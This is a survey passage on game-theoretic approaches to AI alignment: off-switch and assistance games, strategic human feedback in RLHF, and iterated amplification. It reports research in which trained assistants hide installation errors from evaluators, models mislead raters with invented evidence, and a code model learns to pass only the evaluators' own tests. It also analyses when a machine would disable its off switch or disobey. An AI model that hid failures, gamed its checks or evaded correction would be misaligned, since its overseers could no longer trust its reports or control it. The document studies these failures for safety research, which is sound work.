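### A shared payoff

Developers can't give a machine a person's actual payoff, only a way of estimating it, and a convenient substitute may create the wrong incentives. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained assistants to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. In one variant, they made learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions rather than the pair's joint progress. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from working and doing the work itself.

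Even a perfectly shared payoff covers only the person being assisted. Some of Köbis and colleagues' participants asked their agents to cheat, and a machine that maximised only those participants' payoffs would have had no reason to refuse. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) considers when a machine should disobey. It adds that operators should sometimes reject a refusal, because machines can be wrong.

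### Uncertainty that lasts

A machine that is certain what a person wants has no reason to defer to her unless she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person with limited rationality and also finds that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. But an assistant is supposed to learn what a person wants, and it has less reason to defer as it learns more.

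This is a problem if the machine becomes more confident than its evidence justifies. Suppose the person errs 20 per cent of the time and the action has a 60 per cent chance of being good, but the machine puts the chance at 95 per cent. It expects 9 points from acting and 7.5 from deferring, so it acts. At the true chance of 60 per cent, acting is worth only 2 points on average, while deferring is worth 4.

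A designer could prevent this by keeping the machine permanently unsure, but the machine would then sometimes defer when acting would be better. If the action has a 95 per cent chance of being good and the machine treats the chance as 60 per cent, it defers and earns 7.5 points instead of 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that the loss from excessive uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

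They also point out that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information in their game. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

### A reliable person

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. For less extreme cases, they assume that people choose better when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, a person errs 27 per cent of the time when an action would gain or lose 10 points, 12 per cent when it would gain or lose 20, and less than 1 per cent when it would gain or lose 50. This assumption is convenient for safety, but people may do worse in a rare emergency than in an everyday decision.

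*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption and allows any pattern of human error. The machine's choice then depends on only five statistics, which someone still has to measure or estimate.

The type of error also matters. If the person stops a share *a* of good actions and lets through a share *b* of bad ones, deferring in the example is worth 6(1 − *a*) − 4*b* points. If the person approves everything, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so deferring is worth 2 points, the same as acting without asking. If the person stops everything, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so deferring is worth 0 points.

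In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that always obeying a person is the best policy for a machine only if she is perfectly rational. If she sometimes gives bad orders, the machine can serve her better by inferring what she wants from her orders and acting on that, even if it means disobeying. The less rational she is, the more she can eventually benefit from its disobedience, but the longer the machine takes to learn what she wants.

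These results assume that the machine considers everything that might matter to her. In simulations, a machine whose model left out some of these things disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A machine that also considered irrelevant things obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. The paper concludes that designers should make machines err on the side of obedience for now.

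### What each side cannot see

A person can reason perfectly and still be wrong because she lacks information. Suppose a sensor reading that she can't see makes the machine 90 per cent sure that an action is good. Even making the best use of what she knows, she would decide correctly only 80 per cent of the time. Acting is worth 8 points and deferring 7, so the machine acts without deferring to her. In another case, she may know of something that would make the machine's plan disastrous.

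*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) formalises this situation by giving the two players separate observations, and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) does the same for assistance games in general. The obvious remedy is for the machine to tell the person what it has seen. It has no reason to lie if they really share a payoff, but the remedy works only if she has time to understand the message and believes it.

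### People who teach and people who just act

The last premise is that the machine interprets the person's behaviour correctly. Formal models often assume much of this. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a person by her tastes and limited rationality, and assumes that both sides know how these vary.

A machine may not know whether a person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a machine that needs to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always walks on the grass. A machine that expects teaching therefore treats a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden. If the person just happened to take the pavement, the machine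 has learned the wrong rule. A machine that takes behaviour literally learns less from a teacher but avoids this mistake.

Milli and Dragan prove that a machine that expects teaching from a person who is just acting never does better, and can do worse, than a machine that interprets a teacher literally. They assume that each machine responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, and that teaching a literal machine doesn't reduce the payoff.

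They also analysed the routes of 60 people who had crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. Some participants earned points only for their own route, while others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their route. In both groups, an algorithm that took the routes literally inferred the tile values more accurately than one that assumed people were teaching, although the difference was not significant among those who were meant to teach. One reason may be that people vary, since the model of teaching fitted better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of that group. But in simulations, this variation explained only part of the teaching-based algorithm's disadvantage.

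Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal machine can be impossible to correct. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, the person adds a third, and the machine adds the last. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each new block earns a point if it is placed correctly and loses a point if it isn't.

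Suppose the machine starts with an 80 per cent probability that she wants shape B and a 20 per cent probability that she wants shape A. If she wants A, she puts her block at the side. A literal machine assumes that someone who wanted B would do this half the time, so it raises the probability of A only to 33 per cent and puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the machine puts the last one at the side, so she gets B either way. A machine that expects teaching interprets a block at the side as a request for A and a block on top as a request for B, so she can get either shape.

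The table shows the average payoffs in this example if 20 per cent of people really do want A.

| | Person just acts | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Machine interprets her literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Machine expects teaching | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Both papers' arguments hold here. Wrongly expecting a person to teach is the worse mistake, but the machine can get the full 2 points only if it expects teaching. Expecting teaching does better on average if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it also gives people more control, even when the machine's model of them is inaccurate, because the machine responds more to what they do. People can use that control only if they know how the machine will interpret each block. The researchers tested their method in simulations, so their results don't show whether people would work this out.

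### An assistant in a building game

Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistance-game agent with people. A player sees a blueprint of a house but the assistant doesn't, so the assistant has to infer the design from what she builds. There are more than 10^400 possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

The assistant needed a simulated person to train with, and the researchers compared eight. Two were trained to build as efficiently as possible and finished about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42 per cent. Assistants trained with these two did worst when paired with the other simulated people. The researchers chose a simulated person that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people, and it finished 44 per cent in the same time.

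In the main study, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone and with three different assistants, in random order.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 3.1 |
| Expert human player | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game agent than alone, according to a one-sided test. They were impressed by how the agent learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the agent removed others like them.

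This is encouraging evidence that a machine can treat a correction as information about a goal, but it comes from a small study in which mistakes had minor consequences and were easy to undo. The imitation-trained assistant was a weak comparison because, unlike many commercial chatbots, it had not learned from people's comparisons of outputs. Participants were told nothing about their assistants, so the study can't show whether people correct an assistant they know is a machine as they would correct a person.

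### Evidence for relying on a model of the person

A model that predicts people's behaviour well may still be unsafe to rely on, because it may infer their goals badly. Milli and Dragan describe two models of the same nine observations. The first makes the observed actions four times as probable as the second does, but is worse at inferring the goals behind them. It predicts a common action well, but that action reveals the goal under either model, and it is inaccurate on an ambiguous action. Researchers should therefore assign participants goals, as in the building game, and check whether the machine infers them.

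Researchers also need to measure how often people approve the machine's bad proposals and how often they stop its good ones, in decisions with realistic stakes. The more confident the machine is, the more data this takes. If it is 99 per cent sure that its action is good, then in the simple off-switch game deferring to the person is better than acting without asking only if the person's error rate is below 1 per cent. To establish that with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would have to observe about 300 independent decisions without an error.

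These measurements have to come from people who know they are dealing with a machine. The teachers in the tile experiment thought that another person would learn from their routes. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, some students raised their guesses and others lowered them when their opponents were LLMs, so people may also differ in how they teach a machine. An average could hide a minority whom the machine consistently misinterprets. Researchers would have to repeat the tests as people got used to the machine, since someone who learns how it interprets her actions has a reason to act differently.

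No experiment can cover every goal a person might have, so the machine also needs a way to detect that its model has failed. Milli and colleagues suggest having it obey every order during a trial period while it checks whether each one fits at least one goal in its model. If too many orders fit none, the machine should treat its model as incomplete and keep obeying. In their simulations, this check improved results when the model was incomplete and barely worsened them when it was complete.

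## Reward modelling: human feedback as a strategic choice

In an assistance game, the machine has to infer what a person wants from her behaviour. In reward modelling, she provides more direct evidence by judging a system's outputs. Developers have used a version of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The person's judgements are moves in a game because they shape how the trained system will behave. If she knows this, she may give the judgement she expects to have the best effect instead of the one that describes her preference.

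### From comparisons to rewards

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what a user wants from learning how to achieve it. For a chatbot, the reward model gives each answer a score, and developers fit the scores to predict which of two answers to the same question people choose. They then train the chatbot by trial and error to produce high-scoring answers. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing outputs.

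Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ, the chance that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(*r*ᴬ) / (exp(*r*ᴬ) + exp(*r*ᴮ))

How often people choose A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores. They choose A half the time if the scores are equal, 73 per cent of the time if A is one point ahead, and 88 per cent if it is two points ahead. If people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit these choices. These scores predict that people would choose A over C 88 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

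The formula uses people's mistakes. If people err more often when two answers are almost equally good, their error rate shows how far apart the answers are in quality. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that enough comparisons of this kind reveal everything a developer needs to find the best policy. But the proof assumes that people see everything relevant and report their preferences honestly, apart from random error. A person who deliberately picks the worse answer produces the same data as one who prefers it.

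### Using earlier systems to judge later ones

Reward modelling also assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Somebody who can't cook, for example, can still tell a good meal from a bad one. Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as working it out. They reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

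Recursive reward modelling is a proposed method for training agents on tasks that people can't judge unaided. A user first trains simple agents with her own feedback, then uses them to help her judge the next agent. For example, she may be unable to check a 200-page safety assessment of a bridge by herself. Earlier agents could check its calculations, list its assumptions and look for missing cases. She would compare two assessments with their help, and her choices would train the reward model for an agent that writes assessments. That agent could later help her judge something harder.

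The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) points out that each level relies on feedback from the level below. An agent that has learned to overlook a certain kind of error may therefore pass this weakness on to its successors. Leike and colleagues also limit their proposal to one agent and one user, and leave open how to combine different people's preferences.

### A lesson mistaken for a preference

Even a single user may choose differently when she knows a machine is learning from her. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five experiments in which people accepted or rejected offers in the ultimatum game. Some participants knew that their choices would train an AI to make offers. These participants gave up money to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves.

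In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people each accept or reject 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. About half knew they were training an AI they would meet in a later session. They rejected offers of $3 or less significantly more often than the control group did.

These participants may have wanted better offers for themselves later. The second experiment therefore added a group who knew that only other people would meet the AI. This group rejected low offers about as often as those who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups did so significantly more often than the control group.

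Suppose a responder loses 0.2 points of utility for each dollar she gets less than the proposer. An offer of $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8 points to her, so she would normally accept it. If she knows that an AI is learning to make offers from her choices, she may reject the $2 to teach it to offer more. A reward model could easily misread that rejection as a stronger dislike of inequality than she has.

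When a responder in an ultimatum game rejects $2 of a $10 split, a reward model that takes her choice literally infers that she prefers getting nothing to getting $2 while the proposer gets $8. That would be true only if each dollar of the gap between them bothered her more than losing a third of a dollar. More data won't correct the error, because she rejects similar offers for the same reason each time, and averaging removes only random mistakes.

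How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the model. An AI trained to make offers learns what she meant to teach it, but a delegate trained to respond to offers on her behalf turns down $2 that she would have taken.

The developer can't necessarily fix this by telling her that the training is over. In the 2024 study, participants came back to play and learned that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still behaved as if they were training one. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, although some participants may just have wanted to be consistent.

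The evidence from the 2023 experiments has limits. Participants received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $2 cost them ten cents if that round was chosen, or less than half a cent on average. Those training the AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, which may have made them feel watched. They didn't know how the AI would learn from their choices, so they had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

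The participants' motives are also uncertain. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis news article about the 2024 study, Wouter Kool cautions that they may not have thought about future consequences at all. The experiment may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this caution. In this study, participants trained the AI to respond to offers rather than make them. For those who would later make offers to the AI, accepting low offers would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following a social norm more than calculating a best response. Developers therefore can't assume that people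 who know they are training an AI will teach it whatever benefits them most.

### When several people's feedback is combined

People have a different reason to misreport when they disagree about how a system should behave. Suppose three people rate how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ideals are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal.

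| First person's report | Mean of the three reports | Median of the three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (honest) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

If the developers use the mean, the first person can pull the result towards her ideal by exaggerating. If they use the median, she can't pull it below 0.4, and reporting more than 0.4 would only move it further from her ideal.

The others can exaggerate too. If the developers take the mean, the three are in equilibrium when the first reports 0, the second reports 0.2 and the third reports 1. The mean is then 0.4, the same as the median, but nobody has reported honestly, so the developers can't learn from the reports what people want. If only some people exaggerate, the result shifts towards those who do.

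Comparisons allow similar tactics. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how standard reward learning can act like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Suppose five people each compare three answers in pairs. Three of them prefer A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer B to A and A to C. A wins eight comparisons, B wins seven and C wins none. If the two who like B best claim to prefer C, everyone's last choice, to A, then A wins only six and B comes first.

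Twitter users manipulated a real system more crudely in 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with them. They taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### The limits of strategyproof training

A training method is strategyproof if no labeller (a person who compares outputs) can get a policy she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof.

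One of their examples has two labellers and two possible answers. The first labeller might care only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The developers choose the answer with the higher total.

| | Value to first labeller | Value to second labeller | Total if both are honest | Total if the first claims to dislike warmth |
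|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first labeller gets answer B by claiming to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. She gains 0.25 points, and the second labeller loses 0.5.

One strategic labeller among many can do much more damage. In the paper's worst case, she slightly prefers an answer that is worthless to everyone else and has a feature nobody cares about, such as unusual punctuation. She claims to care intensely about the punctuation, so the method selects her answer. The average value to the labellers falls from near its maximum to almost zero, although she gains almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that this is possible for one method, which doesn't mean that labellers usually do it.

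Making a method fully strategyproof can do just as much harm. The paper shows that with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average value, or a tenth for ten labellers.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a voting rule has at least three possible outcomes and nobody can gain by voting dishonestly, the same voter must always get her favourite. Suppose nine labellers value an answer at 1, and the tenth values it at almost 1 but slightly prefers another answer, which the other nine value at 0. If the tenth labeller decides, the total value is 1 instead of nearly 10. Choosing the decider at random doesn't raise the limit.

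Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by making the problem easier. They assume that a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Each feature then resembles the scale for caution, where a median resists exaggeration. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate separately how much weight each labeller gives to each feature, with a margin of error.
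2. Take the median weight for each feature.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

Labellers can still gain a little by misreporting, because estimation errors can affect the median. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per labeller, the most a labeller can gain is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), if each labeller's comparisons cover the full range of things the system might do.

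The remedy is expensive. If we ignore constants and smaller factors, the guarantee limits the loss in average value to

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

To halve the first term, the developers need four times as many labellers. This makes the second term four times as large, so they need 64 times as many comparisons from each labeller to bring it down to half its original size, or 256 times as much data in total. The formula is an upper limit, and a method may do better in practice. But the factor *k* remains in the second term even if all the labellers want the same thing and have no reason to misreport.

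A median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If a third of labellers give a feature a weight of 9 and the rest give it 0, the average weight is 3 but the median is 0. The proof relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labellers grows. It does so if preferences are spread symmetrically, but in this example the two stay 3 apart however many labellers take part.

Other researchers have looked for protection against misreporting with smaller trade-offs. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that limits the gain from misreporting but doesn't remove it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, in its model, RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule if labellers can misstate only which output they prefer, not how strongly. This result can't hold for every way of combining comparisons, since the two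 people who buried answer A lied only about which answer they preferred.

Payments can also encourage honesty. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) builds on a classic scheme that charges each participant for the loss her report causes to others. In the example with detail and warmth, the first labeller would pay 0.5 points for a lie that gains her 0.25. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. Developers usually pay labellers for their work, but this scheme would require charging them for their influence.

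The right amount of protection against strategic misreporting depends on who the labellers are. To misreport to their advantage, labellers must care how the trained system behaves and have some idea how the developers will combine the data. Paid workers who each see a few unrelated comparisons may meet neither condition, and using a median to protect against misreporting would discard information about how strongly they feel. Companies rating answers about their own products would meet the first condition and could learn enough about the method to meet the second.

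### Outputs that only look good

Even honest labellers can train a system badly if they can't see everything it does. Lang and colleagues analyse an AI assistant that installs software while an evaluator sees only a log. A successful installation always appears in the log. If the installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or suppress it.

Suppose the user loses 5 points from a failure the assistant reports and 6 from one it hides, because she discovers the hidden one later. An evaluator who sees no message doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software, in which case the user would lose nothing. If the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 10 per cent, she makes the following estimates.

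| After a failed installation | True value | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaves the error message | −5 | −5 |
| The assistant suppresses it | −6 | −0.6 |

Training on her feedback therefore produces an assistant that hides errors. Reporting the error would score better only if she were more than 83 per cent sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation, because the policy improves its score by increasing how much the evaluator overestimates it. The assistant can do this without intending to deceive.

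Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. Suppose another program leaves no message when it installs successfully, and the evaluator assumes that an empty log means the assistant did nothing. Training then favours an assistant that fills the log with details the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, sacrificing real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if training on an evaluator's partial view produces a policy that is worse than the best one but looks better to the evaluator, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that chance does not affect what the evaluator sees.

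Developers could try to correct for what evaluators believe about what they can't see. In four tests with simulated evaluators whose beliefs were known exactly, standard training never found the best policy, while corrected training found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the remaining test, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the comparisons couldn't show how much the evaluator minded the suppression.

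In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem with real evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. In the first task, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer and the model's argument for it. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

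| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before / after training | Wrong outputs approved before / after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

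Training barely made the outputs more correct, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. This weakens Leike and colleagues' suggestion that explanations make yes-or-no answers easier to check, at least for evaluators in a hurry.

The programming result shows how training can produce something like a best response to the way people judge. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed on harder cases.

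Wen and colleagues' models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages don't describe current systems. Later work found a related pattern but didn't measure evaluators' errors in the same way. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of responses with the top rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. On a test of political neutrality, vague qualifiers rose by about 10 per cent and empty rhetoric by about 6 per cent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can bias a reward model so that the trained system agrees with users too readily.

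### Collecting better feedback

Treiman and colleagues' results suggest asking separately what a person would choose for herself and how she thinks an AI should behave. Developers could use the first answer to train an AI that responds to offers on her behalf, and the second to train one that makes offers to others. Because the change in behaviour persisted, they should ask the first question before they mention training. If they have to mention it earlier, they should explain what the system will learn from her choices.

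To guard against misreporting, developers should keep each labeller's data separate and refit the reward model leaving out one labeller at a time. If leaving out one person changes which outputs score highest, developers should examine her data more closely but not discard it automatically, because she may be honest but have unusual preferences. The benefits of using a median outweigh its drawbacks mainly when labellers have a stake in the result and developers can collect many comparisons from each.

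Wen and colleagues' results show why approval is a poor measure of progress. Developers should include tasks with known answers throughout training and track how often evaluators approve wrong outputs. If approval rises while correctness doesn't, more training on the same feedback is likely to make things worse. Giving evaluators more time or better tools may help, but developers should use the same tasks to check whether it does.

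Where evaluators see only part of what a system does, Lang and colleagues suggest combining quick judgements with some slower ones based on a full view. In the installation example, if developers inspect some of the empty logs and score each hidden failure they find at its true value of −6, the assistant scores better on average by hiding errors unless they inspect more than 81 per cent. If they score each one at −60, inspecting 8 per cent is enough. But this score exaggerates the harm to discourage the assistant from hiding errors, so developers should keep it out of any data they use to estimate what users value.

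Labellers also need an accurate idea of what the system can do. Somebody who thinks a robot can cross a narrow bridge may prefer a route that leads to it, even though the robot would fall off. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing labellers the system's actual behaviour before they judge it, and perhaps again as training continues. The paper notes that this may also show them how their feedback changes the system. Knowing this can help honest labellers give better feedback, but it can also help strategic ones work out which lies are effective. When labellers have a stake in the result, developers could show them examples of the system's behaviour without showing how it changed after their own judgements.

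## Iterated distillation and amplification: people directing copies of an AI

In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a person divides a question among copies of a model and combines their answers, and developers then train the model on the result. The person therefore helps to produce the answer, whereas a labeller in reward modelling judges one that a system has already produced. Like recursive reward modelling, IDA addresses tasks too large for one person to judge unaided, but it also makes the model's training depend on how well the person directs the copies.

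### Two steps and a loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, apply the scheme to a model that answers questions. Each cycle has two steps:

1. In the amplification step, the overseer receives a question and puts a sub-question to a copy of the model. She reads the answer, asks another copy something else, and after a fixed number of sub-questions writes her own answer to the original question.
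2. In the distillation step, developers train the model to predict the answers that the overseer and the copies reached together. A single copy can then answer at once what used to take a team.

In the next cycle, the overseer works with copies of the improved model. At first the model answers at random, so she can answer only the questions she could answer alone. Once the model learns to copy these answers, she can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. If she asks three sub-questions each time and nothing goes wrong, the model imitates one person at the start, a team of four after one more cycle, 13 after two and more than 88,000 after ten.

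The only standard for a good answer is implicit in which sub-questions the overseer asks and how she weighs the replies, so the model learns her values and habits along with her knowledge. To use less of her time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate her decisions, including any careless ones, and use it to generate the training data.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an extra safeguard, in which the overseer and her copies also inspect the model itself whenever it changes.

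Christiano and colleagues tested IDA on five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned them almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. However, the overseer was a hand-written program, not a person, so the experiments can't show whether people can break up realistic questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

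The research organisation Ought studied that problem under the name factored cognition, which means dividing a task into pieces that people can work on separately. A 2021 project on summarising books used the same idea. A model summarises short passages, then summarises the summaries, until one summary covers the whole book. A person can judge each summary by reading only the text it was made from. She can spot a contradiction this way, but she cannot tell whether an earlier summary left out a clue that mattered only because of the ending.

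### One question, many people

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano imagines an idealised version of this process. A person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates the answers she would give with such a machine. In effect, she consults copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano called it his best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment", but a problematic one.

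Suppose a city asks which of two designs for its public transport is better. Christiano and colleagues break this down into which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question raises others, such as what similar projects cost and how this one differs. The table shows the role of the overseer at the top.

| Stage | Trust, check or combine? | What can go wrong |
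|---|---|---|
| She lists the sub-questions | Trusts her own list | She forgets to ask about delays, so no copy looks into them |
| A copy forecasts passenger numbers | Trusts the forecast or checks it | She accepts a wrong forecast because it sounds reasonable |
| Two copies estimate different building costs | Checks both against similar projects | She picks the better-written estimate |
| She weighs lower costs against longer waits in the suburbs | Combines the answers using her own values | The model learns a trade-off that the city would reject |
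| Developers train the next model on her answer | Everyone trusts that the model learned what she meant | The model learns a short cut that fails on other designs |

The last risk comes from distillation keeping the answer and discarding the steps behind it. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, since solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. But an overseer who could check each step of the team's work can no longer do so once a model replaces the team.

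A reader of Christiano's 2018 post pointed out a gap in the definition of HCH. The machine's answers have to match what the person would say after consulting it, but many different machines may satisfy this condition, including strange ones. For example, if the person just repeats the machine's forecast of passenger numbers, any forecast satisfies it. Ending the chain of consultations at some point solves this problem, because the last person has to answer without help. IDA also starts from what the overseer can do alone, but if she accepted the early copies' random answers, she would teach the next model to repeat them.

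### Twenty steps

Small errors add up in a long chain. If an answer depends on 20 steps and each is right with probability 0.95, all of them are right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The puzzle experiments showed the same effect on a smaller scale, as accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of sub-questions.

An obvious remedy is to ask three copies at each step and take the majority answer. If they err independently, the majority is right with probability

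0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993

and all 20 steps succeed with probability 0.993²⁰, or about 0.86. But copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots, so they tend to err together. Suppose half of each copy's errors are shared, meaning that 2.5 per cent of steps mislead every copy in the same way. The table shows the chance that all 20 steps succeed.

| Share of errors that all copies make together | One answer per step | Majority of three | Majority of a very large number |
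|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.86 | almost 1 |
| Half | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With half the errors shared, the values in the third column are already close to the limit, so more copies would mostly waste computing power. A check that doesn't depend on the model helps more. In the network puzzle, for example, the program got the next point on the route from the model and then looked up whether the network contained that connection. A check that catches four fifths of all errors, shared or not, raises the chance of success to 0.82 with only one copy per step.

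Mixing different models may also help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels of seven LLM judges discuss factual questions. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent in panels drawn from five models. In panels of only Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 per cent, which could be chance. This is only indirect evidence about shared errors, because the researchers had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs.

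The same experiments suggest that copies should vote without talking first. When three copies had to reach a consensus, a copy in the minority changed its answer 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a copy in the majority. An overseer who sees three copies agree after a discussion may therefore mistake one opinion for three independent ones.

### Teammates, tools and skipped checks

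Christiano and colleagues argue that copies are easier to coordinate than people because their manager doesn't have to deal with incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. The experiments on social preferences partly support this argument. Participants in von Schenk and colleagues' study gave almost no weight to a machine's earnings when no person received them. This is harmless in IDA because the copies earn nothing and the overseer has no reason to exploit them.

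Treating the copies as tools may even help her. Somebody who thinks of them as teammates might feel rude asking three of them the same question or throwing away an hour of their work. But the participants in those experiments each played a game with a single machine, so we can only guess how people would behave towards a team of copies.

The overseer's own incentives are more worrying. Suppose a check takes her one point of effort and always reveals any error. If a copy errs 5 per cent of the time, she gains from checking only if she would lose more than 20 points from an undetected error. If the model improves and the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the threshold rises to 100 points. Now suppose the city loses 200 points from an undetected error but she loses only 10. Her best response is not to check at either error rate, although the city would want her to.

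An overseer may skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort to her, even if she knows the AI's error rate exactly. Over-reliance looks the same from outside, but it comes from a mistaken belief, which accurate information can correct. If checking isn't worth the effort, the developer has to change her payoffs, for instance by planting a known error in one answer in ten and awarding 15 points for each one she finds. Each check then earns her 1.5 points on average, before counting any real errors.

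This matters more in IDA than in most jobs because developers train a model to imitate the overseer. If she regularly skips a check, she may teach thousands of later copies to skip it, whereas a reviewer who skips a check on one report puts only that report at risk. She might be more careful if she knew this, since participants in Treiman and colleagues' study gave up money to teach an AI fairness. But rejecting a low offer takes much less effort than checking a cost estimate.

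### A manual for overseers

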